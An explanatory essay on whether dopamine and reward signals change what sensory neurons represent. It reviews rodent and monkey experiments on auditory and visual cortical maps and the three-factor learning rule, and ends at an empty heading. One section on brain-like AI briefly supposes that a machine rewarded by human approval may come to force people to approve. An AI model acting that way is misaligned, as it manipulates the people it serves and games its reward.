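# How reward signals reshape sensory and conceptual representations

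## What would it mean to separate knowledge from values in a learning brain?

Animals learn from experience what the world is like and what in it is worth pursuing. Neuroscientists have mostly studied these separately, the first as perception and memory and the second as reward and motivation. But a brain does both at the same time and partly with the same cells, and chemical signals that follow a reward can reach regions that process sights and sounds. Whether these signals change what an animal knows, as well as what it wants, is primarily a question about biology. Researchers who think about artificial learners built on the brain's general plan have also raised it, because they want to know whether a machine's values could stay the same while its knowledge grew.

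A neuron is a cell that fires, sending brief electrical pulses to other neurons across small junctions called synapses. Neurons in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's outer sheet that processes sound, fire more often for some sound frequencies than for others. One neuron might fire fifty times a second for a tone of 8 kilohertz, ten times for 6 and hardly at all for 2. This pattern of responses is called the neuron's tuning. Nearby neurons usually have similar tuning, and the preferred frequency shifts gradually from low to high across the primary auditory cortex. This kind of orderly layout is called a cortical map. The visual cortex has a map of positions in the visual field, and the cortex that handles touch has a map of the body's surface. A representation is a pattern of activity that stands for something in the world, such as a tone or a face.

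Plasticity is lasting change in the strength of connections between neurons. If an auditory neuron's connections from cells that respond to 4 kilohertz grow stronger, its tuning moves towards 4 kilohertz. If this happens to many of its neighbours, that frequency takes up a larger area of the map.

### Reward prediction error and dopamine

A monkey has learned to expect 2 drops of juice after a light comes on, but this time it receives 5. The reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected, so it is 5 − 2 = +3. With 2 drops the error would have been 0, and with none it would have been −2. A simple learner then moves its expectation a fraction of the way towards the reward it received. If the fraction is one tenth, the new expectation is 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3 drops, and a second delivery of 5 drops gives an error of 2.7. After enough repetitions, the monkey expects 5 drops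 and the error falls to 0.

Psychologists worked with rules of this kind in the 1970s, and in the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended them to events that unfold in time, as Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. In Sutton and Barto's method, temporal difference learning, the learner keeps a value function, an estimate of how good each situation is. The estimate counts the reward on hand plus the later rewards that the situation leads to, with distant rewards counting for less. The error at each step is

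$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where *r* is the reward just received, *V(s)* the value of the situation just left, *V(s′)* the value of the one just entered, and *γ* a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. When the light comes on unexpectedly, *V(s′)* jumps, so a positive error occurs at the light, before any juice has arrived.

The error is a single number, so it does not indicate which sight or sound came before the juice. To change how the brain represents sights and sounds, it has to combine with activity already present at the synapses. The usual proposal is a three-factor rule, in which a connection changes according to the activity on both sides of it and a third, broadcast signal such as dopamine.

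Dopamine is a chemical messenger whose release often tracks this error. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques fired more when a reward, or a cue for one, came unexpectedly. The same neurons fired less when an expected reward failed to come and did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010), the response grows with the size of the error, although the range is smaller for disappointments because a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero. Rats that already know that one cue predicts food learn little about a second cue that appears beside it, since the food is no surprise. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues got rats to learn about the second cue anyway by stimulating their dopamine neurons with light. Dudhabhate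 and Costa treat this result as direct confirmation that prediction errors drive learning.

The human brain has only about 400,000 dopamine neurons, according to *Exploring dopamine as the master regulator of brain circuitry* (2025), but their fibres spread widely. The neurons that matter most for reward lie in two adjoining midbrain regions, the substantia nigra pars compacta and the ventral tegmental area (VTA). Both send fibres to the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that is central to choosing actions. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) describes the substantia nigra fibres as running to the dorsal striatum and the VTA fibres as running mainly to the ventral striatum, or nucleus accumbens. VTA fibres also reach the amygdala, the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, according to *State of the Art in Sub-Phenotyping Midbrain Dopamine Neurons* (2024).

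Not every burst of dopamine is about reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) presented rats with pairs of neutral cues, A followed by B and C followed by D, with no food at stake. At first each cue set off a similar peak of dopamine in the striatum. Over repeated trials the peaks shrank, and they shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which they could not. The experimenters then reversed the order for a separate group of five rats, so that B and D came without warning, and the response to B and D returned at once. Dopamine in these rats was tracking prediction errors about events that had no value, which makes the evidence on reward and perception harder to interpret. If a pulse of dopamine alters a sensory representation, the brain may be using the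 pulse as a signal of surprise, in which case the change would tell us little about values.

### A learner with two parts

The cue pairs in that experiment are also an example of learning without reward. When the researchers later paired B with food, rats with a working orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region that represents expected outcomes, looked for food in response to A too. They had learned that A led to B before either cue was paired with food.

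A learner's world model is the part that predicts what is true and what will happen. Many theorists think the brain builds its world model by self-supervised learning, in which it predicts its own incoming data and corrects the model when a prediction fails, without rewards or labels. CompCogNeuro's *Predictive learning*, a textbook chapter, traces the idea to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1867. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives an everyday example in *The Short-Term Predictor* (2026), part of a series on brain-like AI. When you open a closet door, you know immediately that somebody has oiled the hinge because your brain had predicted a certain sound and resistance, and both predictions were wrong.

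When a prediction of this sort fails, the learner gets the right answer in detail, such as how the hinge sounds now. A bad reward indicates only that something went wrong. Byrnes argues that prediction therefore supplies by far the largest share of what the cortex learns, because it delivers far more bits than everything else. That seems hard to dispute as an estimate of where the information comes from, but it leaves open whether a signal with far fewer bits could determine where the information ends up or how much of it the brain retains.

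Predictive accuracy alone gives a learner no reason to choose one action over another. In Byrnes's example, if I predict that I will sing and then sing, my prediction is correct, but it would have been just as correct if I had predicted that I would dance and then danced. A learner that has to act therefore needs something besides a world model, and in Byrnes's account that is a value function trained by reward. *Perils of Under- vs Over-Sculpting AGI Desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the result as two learning algorithms that run side by side throughout life. If someone tells you that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, your world model changes but your desires stay the same. If you try a new activity and find it very pleasant, you want to do it again. This second change is mainly in valence, which is how good or bad something seems to the brain considering it.

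In *Two Subsystems* (2026), another post in the series, Byrnes divides the brain into regions that learn from scratch and regions that don't. The learning subsystem, more than 90% of the human brain by volume, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its connections start out more or less random, and its early output is useless to the animal. The steering subsystem is essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains innate circuits for behaviors such as shivering, hunger and flight, and it sends the learning subsystem its reward signals. Byrnes uses this division to explain why a human and a squirrel pursue such different goals even though their cortexes run roughly similar learning algorithms. The human brainstem sends something like a reward for social standing, while the squirrel's sends one for burying nuts in the autumn. He says this is oversimplified.

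Each subsystem processes sensory input separately. Visual input goes both to the visual cortex and to the superior colliculus, an older structure in the brainstem. Byrnes argues that this duplication is necessary. A mouse should run from a dark shape that expands overhead, because the shape is often a bird of prey, but evolution can wire in that reaction only if the neurons that detect the shape are predictable in advance. In a cortex that learns from scratch, they aren't. The innate part of the reward calculation therefore has to rely on sensory circuits that learning does not rearrange. In this respect, the source of reward is independent of the world model from the start, though the world model may still depend on reward.

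*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) offers some biological support for the division. In recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes they express, the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby deep regions have the greatest variety of cell types, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum consist of vast numbers of cells of comparatively few types. Chen and Macosko interpret this as a sign of an innate steering system with many special-purpose parts and a learning system that grows by copying a standard module. They add that what a patch of cortex represents depends mostly on its inputs and training data. The atlases fit that claim, but because they only count cell types, they cannot show whether the same training data would shape the cortex in the same way under different rewards.

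In his summary of the 2026 revision of the series, Byrnes lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, because they think evolution equipped it with specialised modules. This dispute matters less here than it might seem, because a cortex with plenty of innate structure could still learn the rest of what it knows without regard to reward, and one that learns from scratch could be thoroughly shaped by reward.

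### The separation hypothesis

Take two learners that start out identical and receive the same stream of sensory input, *s*, for the same length of time. Give them different streams of reward, *r*₁ and *r*₂. Write *W(s, r)* for the world model that results and *V(s, r)* for the value function. The separation hypothesis is that

$$W(s, r_1) = W(s, r_2)$$

for any two reward streams, while the value functions may differ as much as you like. A representation that breaks the equality is value-laden: it would have been different had the learner's rewards been different, its sensory input being the same. Since real brains are noisy, "equal" has to mean no further apart than two animals with the same rewards would be.

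Suppose two rats hear the same thousand tones in the same order. An experimenter stimulates one rat's dopamine neurons after every 4-kilohertz tone and the other's after every 9-kilohertz tone, then maps both auditory cortices. If the brain learns knowledge separately from values, the maps should match.

Using juice as the reward would have confounded this example. Taste is sensory input, so a rat that drinks after the low tone receives different input from one that drinks after the high tone. Even a perfectly neutral world model should register that difference, because it is a fact about the cage that juice follows the low tone. Knowing this fact doesn't make the rat's knowledge value-laden. Behaviour is another confound, because a rat that wants juice moves towards the spout and sees and hears other things on the way. Stimulating the dopamine neurons directly avoids the taste, though the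 rat may well feel something, and passive exposure to the tones removes most of the differences in behaviour.

The best argument for expecting the maps to match comes from an older essay by Byrnes, *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), and concerns wishful thinking. He imagines redesigning a man, Ned, so that whenever something very bad happens, every synapse in his brain changes in whatever direction would make it less likely to happen again. Ned goes camping in the outback, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. He becomes less keen on camping in the outback, as the designer intended. But he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. An animal that learned this way would not survive long. Byrnes concludes that evolution had good reason to keep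 the main reward signal from driving much of the brain's sensory learning.

The argument is sound, but it counts against only one use of reward, which is training perception to produce pleasant percepts. Ned's brain could instead have used the same bad experience to make his vision better at telling spiders from other black shapes, because that distinction had turned out to matter. This would not be wishful, and it would make Ned safer. But his visual representations would then depend on what had been good or bad for him, so the equality would not hold.

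Byrnes seems to leave room for this. In the same essay, he suggests that low-level sensory processing relies on prediction alone, without directly involving reinforcement learning, while some higher sensory areas appear to receive a separate reward signal for finding and attending to important things, whether good or bad. He is therefore most firmly committed to separation in early sensory cortex, and a dopamine signal that reliably changed tuning there would count against his account.

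### What depends on it for a machine

Byrnes is interested in this because he expects somebody to eventually build an artificial general intelligence modeled on the brain, with a world model, a value function and a reward function that programmers write. Such a machine would never stop learning, which he considers dangerous because any reward function people can write has flaws. The longer the value function trains on it, the more closely the machine's desires fit those flaws along with the rest. If human approval is part of the reward, the machine may come to want to force people to approve.

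One response, which Byrnes examines without endorsing any finished method, is to stop the value function from updating, either altogether or in certain situations, while the world model keeps learning, since a machine that could not learn how things work would be of little use. This assumes that a designer can switch off one kind of learning and leave the other running. Byrnes expects beliefs and desires to sit in two distinct but connected learned structures, whereas John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, expects a single large structure that contains both implicitly. If Wentworth is right, or if reward has been shaping the world model too, then freezing the value function freezes only some of the machine's values, because the others are in its concepts, which keep changing.

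In a brain, at any rate, there is no shortage of ways for reward to get in. Writing in *Asterisk*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes the steering subsystem as controlling both what the learning subsystem learns from and when it learns, which already gives two of the four routes that are worth telling apart:

1. Reward steers what the learner samples, since an animal looks, listens and goes where reward has been.
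2. Reward gates how much the learner takes in, so that the same input leaves a deeper trace when dopamine accompanies it.
3. Reward selects which distinctions the learner keeps, so that two sounds with different consequences stay distinct while two with the same consequence may blur together.
4. Reward enters the representation as content, when the activity that stands for a thing also comes to carry how good the thing is.

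Sampling works by changing the sensory input, so an experiment that holds the input fixed removes the effect of sampling. Gating, selection and content would each still make *W*(*s*, *r*₁) and *W*(*s*, *r*₂) differ.

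## Can a dopamine signal change what sensory neurons respond to?

In *Cortical remodelling induced by activity of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, Bao, Chan and Merzenich (2001) came close to running the imagined experiment in which rats hear the same tones but get different dopamine signals. They implanted an electrode in each rat's VTA and let the rat press a bar for brief bursts of current. To make certain the stimulation was rewarding, they chose the weakest current that kept the rat pressing at least once every two seconds. During the experiment, the rats received this current without having to press. Seven rats heard a short train of pips at 9 kilohertz and received a tenth of a second of current 500 or 925 milliseconds after the train began. These pairings came 12 to 28 seconds apart for two hours a day over 20 days, for a total of roughly 7,000.

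A day after the last session, the experimenters anaesthetised the rats and lowered a recording electrode into the auditory cortex at many sites. At each site they played 60 pure tones at eight loudness levels. They defined the site's best frequency as the one that triggered a response at the lowest loudness.

Sites tuned to within about a third of an octave of 9 kilohertz (an octave is a doubling of frequency) filled 23.4% of the primary auditory cortex in six untrained rats and 33.4% in the paired rats. The 9-kilohertz zone grew from about 0.29 to 0.40 square millimetres, but the primary area as a whole did not grow. The neighbouring zones, around 5.9 and 13.6 kilohertz, shrank, while those for more distant frequencies stayed the same size. Neurons tuned near 9 kilohertz also came to respond to a narrower range of frequencies. They did not fire more spikes per tone or respond sooner, which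 suggests that the stimulation had not simply made the cortex more excitable.

A second area, behind and below the primary auditory cortex, changed more drastically. In untrained rats it responds weakly to tones and has no clear preference among them. In the paired rats it responded strongly, and almost exclusively to 9 kilohertz. Its neurons also tended to fire at the same time as those in the 9-kilohertz zone of the primary cortex, even in silence and usually across a distance of more than a millimetre. Bao and colleagues think the area is probably an association area, which combines sounds with information from other senses and from circuits involved in emotion.

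Four control rats heard the tone without stimulation and two received stimulation without the tone. Neither group's maps changed significantly. Three more rats went through the full pairing, but half an hour before each session they received drugs that block the two main types of dopamine receptor. Their 9-kilohertz zone filled 18.1% of the cortex, which was not significantly different from the untrained rats. A small effect could easily have gone undetected in groups this small, though probably not one as large as the pairing produced.

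The rats that only heard the tone and the rats that also received stimulation heard the same sounds, so under the separation hypothesis their maps should have matched. The maps differed in the primary auditory cortex, where, on Byrnes's account, learning depends only on prediction.

### Why the order of events matters

Perhaps stimulating the VTA just arouses the cortex and makes it more plastic for a while, and the area that responds to the 9-kilohertz tone grows only because that tone is playing at the time. If so, the area that responds to a tone played just after the stimulation should grow too, since arousal presumably outlasts a tenth of a second of current.

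Bao and colleagues tested this in three more rats. A 4-kilohertz tone started half a second before the stimulation, and a 9-kilohertz tone started half a second after it. The rats heard both tones equally often. The zone for 4 kilohertz expanded and the zone for 9 kilohertz shrank. The second field became tuned to 4 kilohertz but not to 9.

It seems unlikely that the leading tone simply took territory from the trailing one, since 9 kilohertz is more than an octave above 4 and frequencies that far from the paired tone kept their territory in the main experiment. *Suppression of cortical representation through backward conditioning*, a 2003 follow-up by Bao, Chan, Zhang and Merzenich, also addressed this possibility. When a tone was presented after the VTA stimulation, its representation in the primary auditory cortex shrank. A general rise in arousal could explain why a representation grows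 more or less, but not why the same tone and stimulation have opposite effects when their order is reversed.

In *Ventral tegmental area activation promotes firing precision and strength through circuit inhibition*, Lou, Luo and colleagues (2014) recorded from 13 neurons in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. When they played a burst of noise 300 milliseconds after stimulating the VTA, the neurons fired for about 15 milliseconds instead of 40 and produced an average of 1.2 spikes instead of 2.5, because the stimulation had strengthened inhibition in the surrounding circuit. The response was back to normal when they played the noise alone 15 to 30 seconds later, so this was not the lasting change that Bao and colleagues mapped, but it could be where that change starts. A tone that follows the stimulation arrives while the cortex's responses are briefly reduced. If connections weaken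 when neurons respond weakly, the area of cortex that responds to that tone would shrink without the cortex working out which sounds predict reward.

A shrinking map does not imply that the animal is ignoring the sound. When Seitz and colleagues (2022) used light to silence dopamine neurons in the VTA, rats learned less about cues that came after a reward. Dopamine evidently helps animals learn about events that follow a reward as well as those that precede it, even though the cortical map changes in opposite directions in the two cases.

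### Does the animal have to learn what the tone means?

Bao's rats received the stimulation whatever they did, but in *Conditioned tone control of brain reward behavior produces highly specific representational gain* (Hui and colleagues, 2009), eleven rats had to poke their noses into a port to get VTA stimulation. It usually came in short bursts. A 20-second tone at 2 kilohertz signaled that the bursts would become much longer after the tone's first ten seconds. Seven of the rats learned this and poked faster during those ten seconds, before the longer bursts began.

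In these seven rats, the area of primary auditory cortex tuned to the half octave around 2 kilohertz grew. In the other four, the map looked like those of nine untrained rats, even though the stimulation was just as rewarding. Hui and colleagues conclude that a sound has to gain control over behaviour before the cortical area tuned to it expands, which would mean that dopamine arriving with the sound is not enough.

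The comparison is suggestive, but nobody assigned the rats to the two groups. The change in the map might have come first and helped those seven rats use the tone, or some third difference might explain both. The timing was also much looser than in Bao's experiment. The large reward started ten seconds into the tone, and the rats also earned small rewards in silence, so the tone was a weaker predictor of when dopamine would come. A learning rule that depends on close timing between sound and dopamine could therefore produce a weaker effect here, whether or not the rats understood what the tone meant. Four rats are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

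### Monkeys and a test of perception

Wim Vanduffel, a neuroscientist at KU Leuven, leads a group that studies visual perceptual learning, the improvement in seeing a stimulus that comes with practice. He chose to work with monkeys because, as he explains in a conference abstract, the dopamine pathways to the cortex are much more extensive in primates than in rodents.

In *Ventral midbrain stimulation induces perceptual learning and cortical plasticity in primates*, Arsenault and Vanduffel (2019) showed macaques visual stimuli that were irrelevant to their task and paired them with electrical stimulation of the VTA. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, showed that activity in the visual cortex increased and that its patterns became easier for a computer to classify. The pairing also improved the monkeys' perception, which neither of the rat experiments had tested.

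Blood flow is an indirect measure of neural activity, so Herpers (2021), in *Stimulation of the ventral tegmental area induces visual cortical plasticity*, recorded spikes from individual sites in the cortex. The study paired VTA stimulation with a striped pattern at one orientation while a difficult, unrelated task held the monkeys' attention. The change also appeared in the firing of neurons. *Electrical stimulation of the macaque ventral tegmental area drives category-selective learning* (2021) used faces and bodies shown below the threshold of awareness. Pairing these images with VTA stimulation improved perception selectively by category, and activity changed in early visual areas as well as later visual and frontal ones.

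These designs make it unlikely that the monkeys improved because they paid more attention to the paired stimulus during training, but the stimulus may still have drawn more attention during later tests. *Few pairings of electrical micro-stimulation* (2022) reports stronger responses in visual cortex after one brief session, so the effect does not need weeks of pairing.

### What else does the electrode excite?

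Electric current excites whatever is near the electrode's tip, and up to 40% of the cells in the VTA release transmitters other than dopamine, according to Mylius, Happel and colleagues (2014) in *Fast transmission from the dopaminergic ventral midbrain to the sensory cortex*. They stimulated 567 sites in and around the dopamine regions of three awake macaques. Neurons in the auditory cortex responded after about 35 milliseconds. They attribute this short delay to fast transmitters such as glutamate, which dopamine neurons can also release. A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor altered these responses for tens of minutes, so dopamine seems to adjust the fast signal over a longer period.

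The dopamine receptor blockers in Bao's experiment partly answer this objection. They should not have affected glutamate receptors, yet they prevented the map from changing, so the effect needs dopamine. But the drugs reached the whole brain, and dopamine fibres are sparse in the sensory cortex of rodents, so the dopamine might have acted elsewhere, such as in the striatum or on the cells that supply the cortex with acetylcholine. Bao and colleagues doubt that acetylcholine explains their result, because directly stimulating its source enlarges the zones for neighbouring frequencies instead of shrinking them.

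The stimulation is also unnatural because the electrode keeps producing a dopamine burst on every trial, as if the reward were still a surprise. After a few hundred pairings the tone predicts the current very well, and a natural dopamine response to a fully expected reward would have faded. Bao and colleagues used 100 pulses a second, and the choice of rate matters. In *Frequency- and State-Dependent Network Effects of Electrical Stimulation*, Murris, Arsenault and Vanduffel (2020) stimulated the VTA of two macaques at 10, 20, 50 and 100 pulses a second, and the effects across the brain depended on the rate and on whether the animals were awake.

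Optogenetics partly avoids this problem. Researchers make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, so that light delivered through a fibre makes those cells fire but not their neighbours. Brunk, Deane and colleagues (2019) used this method in gerbils. In *Optogenetic stimulation of the VTA modulates a frequency-specific gain of thalamocortical inputs*, they paired VTA stimulation with tones across the whole hearing range for seven and a half minutes. Responses in the deep layers of the auditory cortex grew for more than half an hour, mainly to the frequencies that each site already preferred, and tuning there became sharper. Tuning in the middle layers, which receive the main input from the ear, stayed the same. However, the method targeted excitatory cells in general, including some that don't release dopamine. Because every tone accompanied the stimulation, the experiment could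 show amplification but not a shift towards one chosen tone.

Bayazitov, Teubner and colleagues (2024) come closer to a decisive test in *Sound-evoked adenosine release in cooperation with neuromodulatory circuits permits auditory cortical plasticity*. They put the light-sensitive protein only in the dopamine neurons of mice, and paired light on those neurons' fibres in the auditory cortex with a 9.8-kilohertz tone. They imaged the same auditory cortex neurons before and after the pairing. Tuning shifted towards 9.8 kilohertz in every mouse.

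This answers most of the objection about other cell types, and it shows that the fibres in rodent auditory cortex, though sparse, are enough to start the process. But light on a fibre can trigger impulses that travel back to the midbrain and out along other branches, and the dopamine neurons may also have released glutamate.

### Does a larger map mean better hearing?

Bao and colleagues did not test whether their rats heard 9 kilohertz any better, and having more of the map devoted to that tone doesn't guarantee it. To tell 9 kilohertz from 9.2, a brain relies mostly on neurons whose firing changes steeply between the two. For a neuron tuned to exactly 9, that tone falls at the flat top of its tuning curve, where a small change in frequency barely changes its firing. More such neurons could make the tone easier to detect in noise without making it easier to distinguish from similar tones.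 Hearing might get worse around 5.9 and 13.6 kilohertz, where the map had shrunk. The sharper tuning in Bao's rats would help, because a narrower curve has steeper sides, but the map alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

Individual neurons also do not all shift the same way. In *Learning-related heterogeneous associative plasticity in the auditory cortex*, Novak describes imaging single cells after fear conditioning, in which one tone signalled a shock and a control tone did not. Some cells shifted their tuning towards the shock tone and others towards the control tone. This pattern would make sense if the cortex was getting better at telling the two tones apart, but not if more cells were simply coming to prefer the shock tone.

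Bayazitov and colleagues measured hearing directly. They played mice a steady 16.4-kilohertz tone, briefly changed its frequency, and then played a loud noise. A mouse that notices the change startles less at the noise, so the smallest change that reduces the startle indicates how finely the mouse can distinguish frequencies. The test needs no training and offers no reward, so a mouse that had only come to like the tone would have no obvious advantage.

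After the researchers paired a 16.4-kilohertz tone with light on the dopamine fibres, the mice's threshold for discriminating frequencies fell by about 70%. A mouse that had needed a 10% change in frequency to detect a difference would now need about 3%. The mice's startle response to the noise alone was unchanged. Electrical stimulation of the VTA lowered the threshold by about 60% when it accompanied the tone used in the test. Pairing it with an 8.2-kilohertz tone did not improve discrimination at 16.4 kilohertz, and neither did stimulation without a tone.

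This is good evidence that a dopamine signal can improve perception as well as rearrange a sensory map. It is less clear how long the improvement lasts. Bao made the maps a day after the last pairing, and a change that disappeared within a month would affect what an animal knows much less than a lasting one.

### A signal of reward or of importance?

Bayazitov and colleagues also found a likely reason why adult mice need the dopamine. When a sound plays, the fibres that carry auditory signals to the cortex release adenosine, which suppresses plasticity. Stimulating the VTA along with a sound cut this release by nearly half, and a drug that blocks one family of dopamine receptors prevented this reduction. When the researchers made the fibres produce extra adenosine, the same pairing no longer shifted tuning or improved hearing.

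Dopamine appears to release a brake on learning in the adult cortex. Earlier experiments had shown that adult mice with artificially low adenosine change their tuning after just hearing a tone, as very young mice do. Dopamine therefore acts as a gate, determining whether the cortex learns whatever sound is present. But gating can't fully explain the results, because lifting a brake for a few seconds does not explain why a tone that comes just after the stimulation loses cortical territory.

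Events other than rewards also lift the brake. A mild tail shock reduced adenosine release by about 45%, much as VTA stimulation did, and fear conditioning made the mice better at telling frequencies apart. Stimulating the cells that supply acetylcholine also lifted it. The cortex in these mice seems to respond to a sign that something important is happening, whether good or bad.

Byrnes allowed for roughly this kind of signal, but only in some higher sensory areas. In the rat experiments, its effects also appeared in the primary auditory cortex, so his claim that early sensory areas learn only from prediction looks too strict. The results don't contradict his argument about wishful thinking, because no animal was made to hear a pleasant sound that wasn't there, and the mice whose dopamine fibres fired with the tone heard it more accurately.

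## How does a reward signal select which connections change?

In Bayazitov's mice, dopamine shifted tuning towards the tone that accompanied it, even though the same patch of cortex contains cells that prefer other frequencies. Selecting the right connections is harder with an ordinary reward, because the reward often comes a second or more after the sight or sound that predicted it. By then, the neurons that responded to that sight or sound have stopped firing and others are active.

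In *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) review how synapses might bridge this gap. They also point out that most neurons that release dopamine, acetylcholine, serotonin or noradrenaline branch across large regions of the cortex. A pulse of one of these chemicals therefore reaches many synapses at once, most of which had nothing to do with the reward.

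One proposed answer is that each synapse keeps a temporary record of its own activity. When the neurons on both sides are active together, molecules at the synapse enter a short-lived state called an eligibility trace. The connection changes strength only if a third signal, such as dopamine, arrives before the trace fades. Suppose an input reaches two neurons and only one of them fires. Only the synapse onto that neuron has a trace, so a pulse of dopamine that reaches both synapses changes only that one.

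### The three-factor rule with numbers

A simple form of the rule is

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(m + \delta)\,e$$

where Δ*w* is the change in the strength of a connection, *η* a learning rate, *δ* the reward prediction error and *m* a level of plasticity that is present without any reward. The trace, *e*, starts at 1 when the two neurons fire together and then decays. If it decays with a time constant of one second, and juice arrives one second after a tone, the trace has fallen to 0.37. Take *η* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.2:

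| What happens one second after the tone | *δ* | Δ*w* |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, and the animal expected none | 0 | +0.007 |
| An unexpected reward | +1 | +0.044 |
| A fully expected reward | 0 | +0.007 |
| Nothing, though the animal fully expected a reward | −1 | −0.030 |

These numbers are illustrative. For a synapse that was not involved in the response to the tone, *e* is 0, and so is every entry in the last column.

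The unexpected reward makes the change six times larger at every synapse that has a trace. If a fan was humming when the juice came, connections that carry the hum get the same boost. Only repetition can separate the tone from the hum. Surprising rewards keep following the tone, while good surprises and disappointments follow the hum about equally often, so the effects of *δ* on the hum's connections roughly cancel. In *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback*, Legenstein, Pecevski and Maass (2008) worked out mathematically when this kind of rule succeeds. Their analysis implies that neurons can learn to recognise particular firing patterns in their inputs even though every synapse receives the same reward signal.

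In the third row of the table, the juice adds nothing to the change in the connection because the animal already fully expects it. If the animal's expectation moves a tenth of the way towards the reward on each trial, the errors run 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 10 however long training continues. Reward therefore adds at most 0.1 × 0.37 × 10 = 0.37 to the connection in total. The baseline adds only 0.0074 per trial, but its total reaches 0.37 after 50 trials and keeps growing.

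The equation omits factors that determine whether the early boost leaves a lasting difference. If connections have a maximum strength, an animal that hears the tone without reward may eventually reach the same maximum, in which case reward only sped up the change. If frequencies compete for space in a map of fixed size, as they seemed to in Bao's rats, the early boost could make a permanent difference.

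In temporal difference learning, however, the error moves to the tone if the tone comes without warning, and it could keep strengthening connections active at that moment. The electrode in Bao's experiment also kept *δ* from falling. With the numbers above, its 7,000 pairings would add 259 to a connection instead of 0.37. That is absurdly large for a real synapse, but it shows how much brain stimulation may exaggerate the effect of reward in ordinary learning.

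### How good is the evidence for the rule?

Theorists proposed eligibility traces decades before anyone could observe one directly. In an earlier review covering work up to the end of 2013, Gerstner and colleagues found that direct evidence was still missing. By 2018 they could cite experiments in the striatum, the cortex and the hippocampus. In these, a synapse changed even when researchers activated both sides of it and then waited before supplying a neuromodulator, a chemical such as dopamine that adjusts how other signals act.

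Experiments also support the baseline *m*. *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning*, a modelling paper on animals that learn to control the firing of their own neurons, cites experiments in which synapses both strengthened and weakened regardless of dopamine concentration. It also notes that when experimenters stop rewarding a neuron for firing faster, its rate drifts back to where it started, as it would if some learning continued without reward. Several earlier models could learn such tasks only if this background learning was absent. A learner with a baseline cannot always collect the most reward, because its connections partly follow its input.

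The equation is too simple in at least one respect. *Learning with three factors* (Kuśmierz, Isomura and Toyoizumi, 2017) reports that activating one type of dopamine receptor in the hippocampus causes synapses that would have weakened to strengthen instead. In the equation, if *e* were negative at such a synapse, a positive *δ* would only weaken it more. Gerstner and colleagues allow for separate traces for strengthening and weakening, which would let dopamine favour one over the other.

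They also allow the third signal to represent punishment, surprise or novelty instead of reward, and several chemicals could carry it.

### Acetylcholine as the third signal

Most of the acetylcholine that reaches the cortex from outside comes from the nucleus basalis, a group of cells at the base of the forebrain. In *Cortical map reorganization enabled by nucleus basalis activity*, Kilgard and Merzenich (1998) implanted electrodes there in 21 rats and paired brief bursts of current with a tone, 300 to 500 times a day for 20 to 25 days. The design was much like that of the dopamine experiment by Bao, Chan and Merzenich three years later. The current had no visible effect on behaviour and did not wake sleeping rats. A day after the last session, the area of primary auditory cortex that responded to the paired tone had nearly doubled.

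Kilgard's thesis, *Nucleus basalis activity enables spatial and temporal plasticity in rat auditory cortex* (1998), reports the controls. Four of the rats also heard two other frequencies as often as the paired tone, but never within eight seconds of the current, and these tones had no measurable effect on the map. In two more rats, a toxin had destroyed most of the cells that supply the cortex with acetylcholine, and the same pairing produced no significant growth, though two animals is a very small sample. Other chemicals may also contribute, since only about a third of the nucleus basalis cells that project to the cortex release acetylcholine.

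The current began 50 milliseconds after the tone started in 15 rats and 200 milliseconds before it in six, and Kilgard saw no difference in the outcome. In the dopamine experiments, reversing the order reversed the effect. The current in the nucleus basalis put the cortex into an alert state for a second or two, so acetylcholine may simply allow any sound within that period to change the cortex, whether the sound comes before or after the signal.

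The cortex changed differently depending on which sound accompanied the chemical signal. A steady tone left the neurons' tuning about as wide as before, at roughly one octave. A rapid train of six short tones widened it to about one and a half octaves, while two different tones more than an octave apart, presented in random order, narrowed it to 0.7 octaves. Monkeys that practise comparable tasks for months show similar changes. Kilgard infers that the input and a well-timed chemical signal are enough to determine the direction of change, without task-specific instructions from another brain region.

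Froemke (2007) recorded from inside single neurons while pairing a sound with nucleus basalis stimulation. Within seconds, inhibition of the response to that sound fell sharply, and then excitation grew. The stimulation lasted only a few minutes, but the neurons kept changing for hours, as inhibition slowly rose again until it balanced the stronger excitation. By then, the neurons preferred a different sound than they had before the pairing.

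It is less certain that the cortex always needs acetylcholine to change its maps. Ramanathan (2009) lists many experiments in which destroying the cells that supply acetylcholine prevented maps from changing, but also a 2005 experiment in which the auditory map's reorganisation cast doubt on this requirement.

Acetylcholine is not a pure reward signal either. Hegedüs, Sviatkó and colleagues (2022), in *Cholinergic activity reflects reward expectations and predicts behavioral responses*, recorded from the neurons that release it in mice. These neurons responded more strongly to surprising rewards than to expected ones, as dopamine neurons do. But they also fired more after punishments, when a dopamine neuron that tracks *δ* would fire less. In the three-factor rule, a signal like this would strengthen connections after both good and bad events.

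### Neurons that learn when the reward will come

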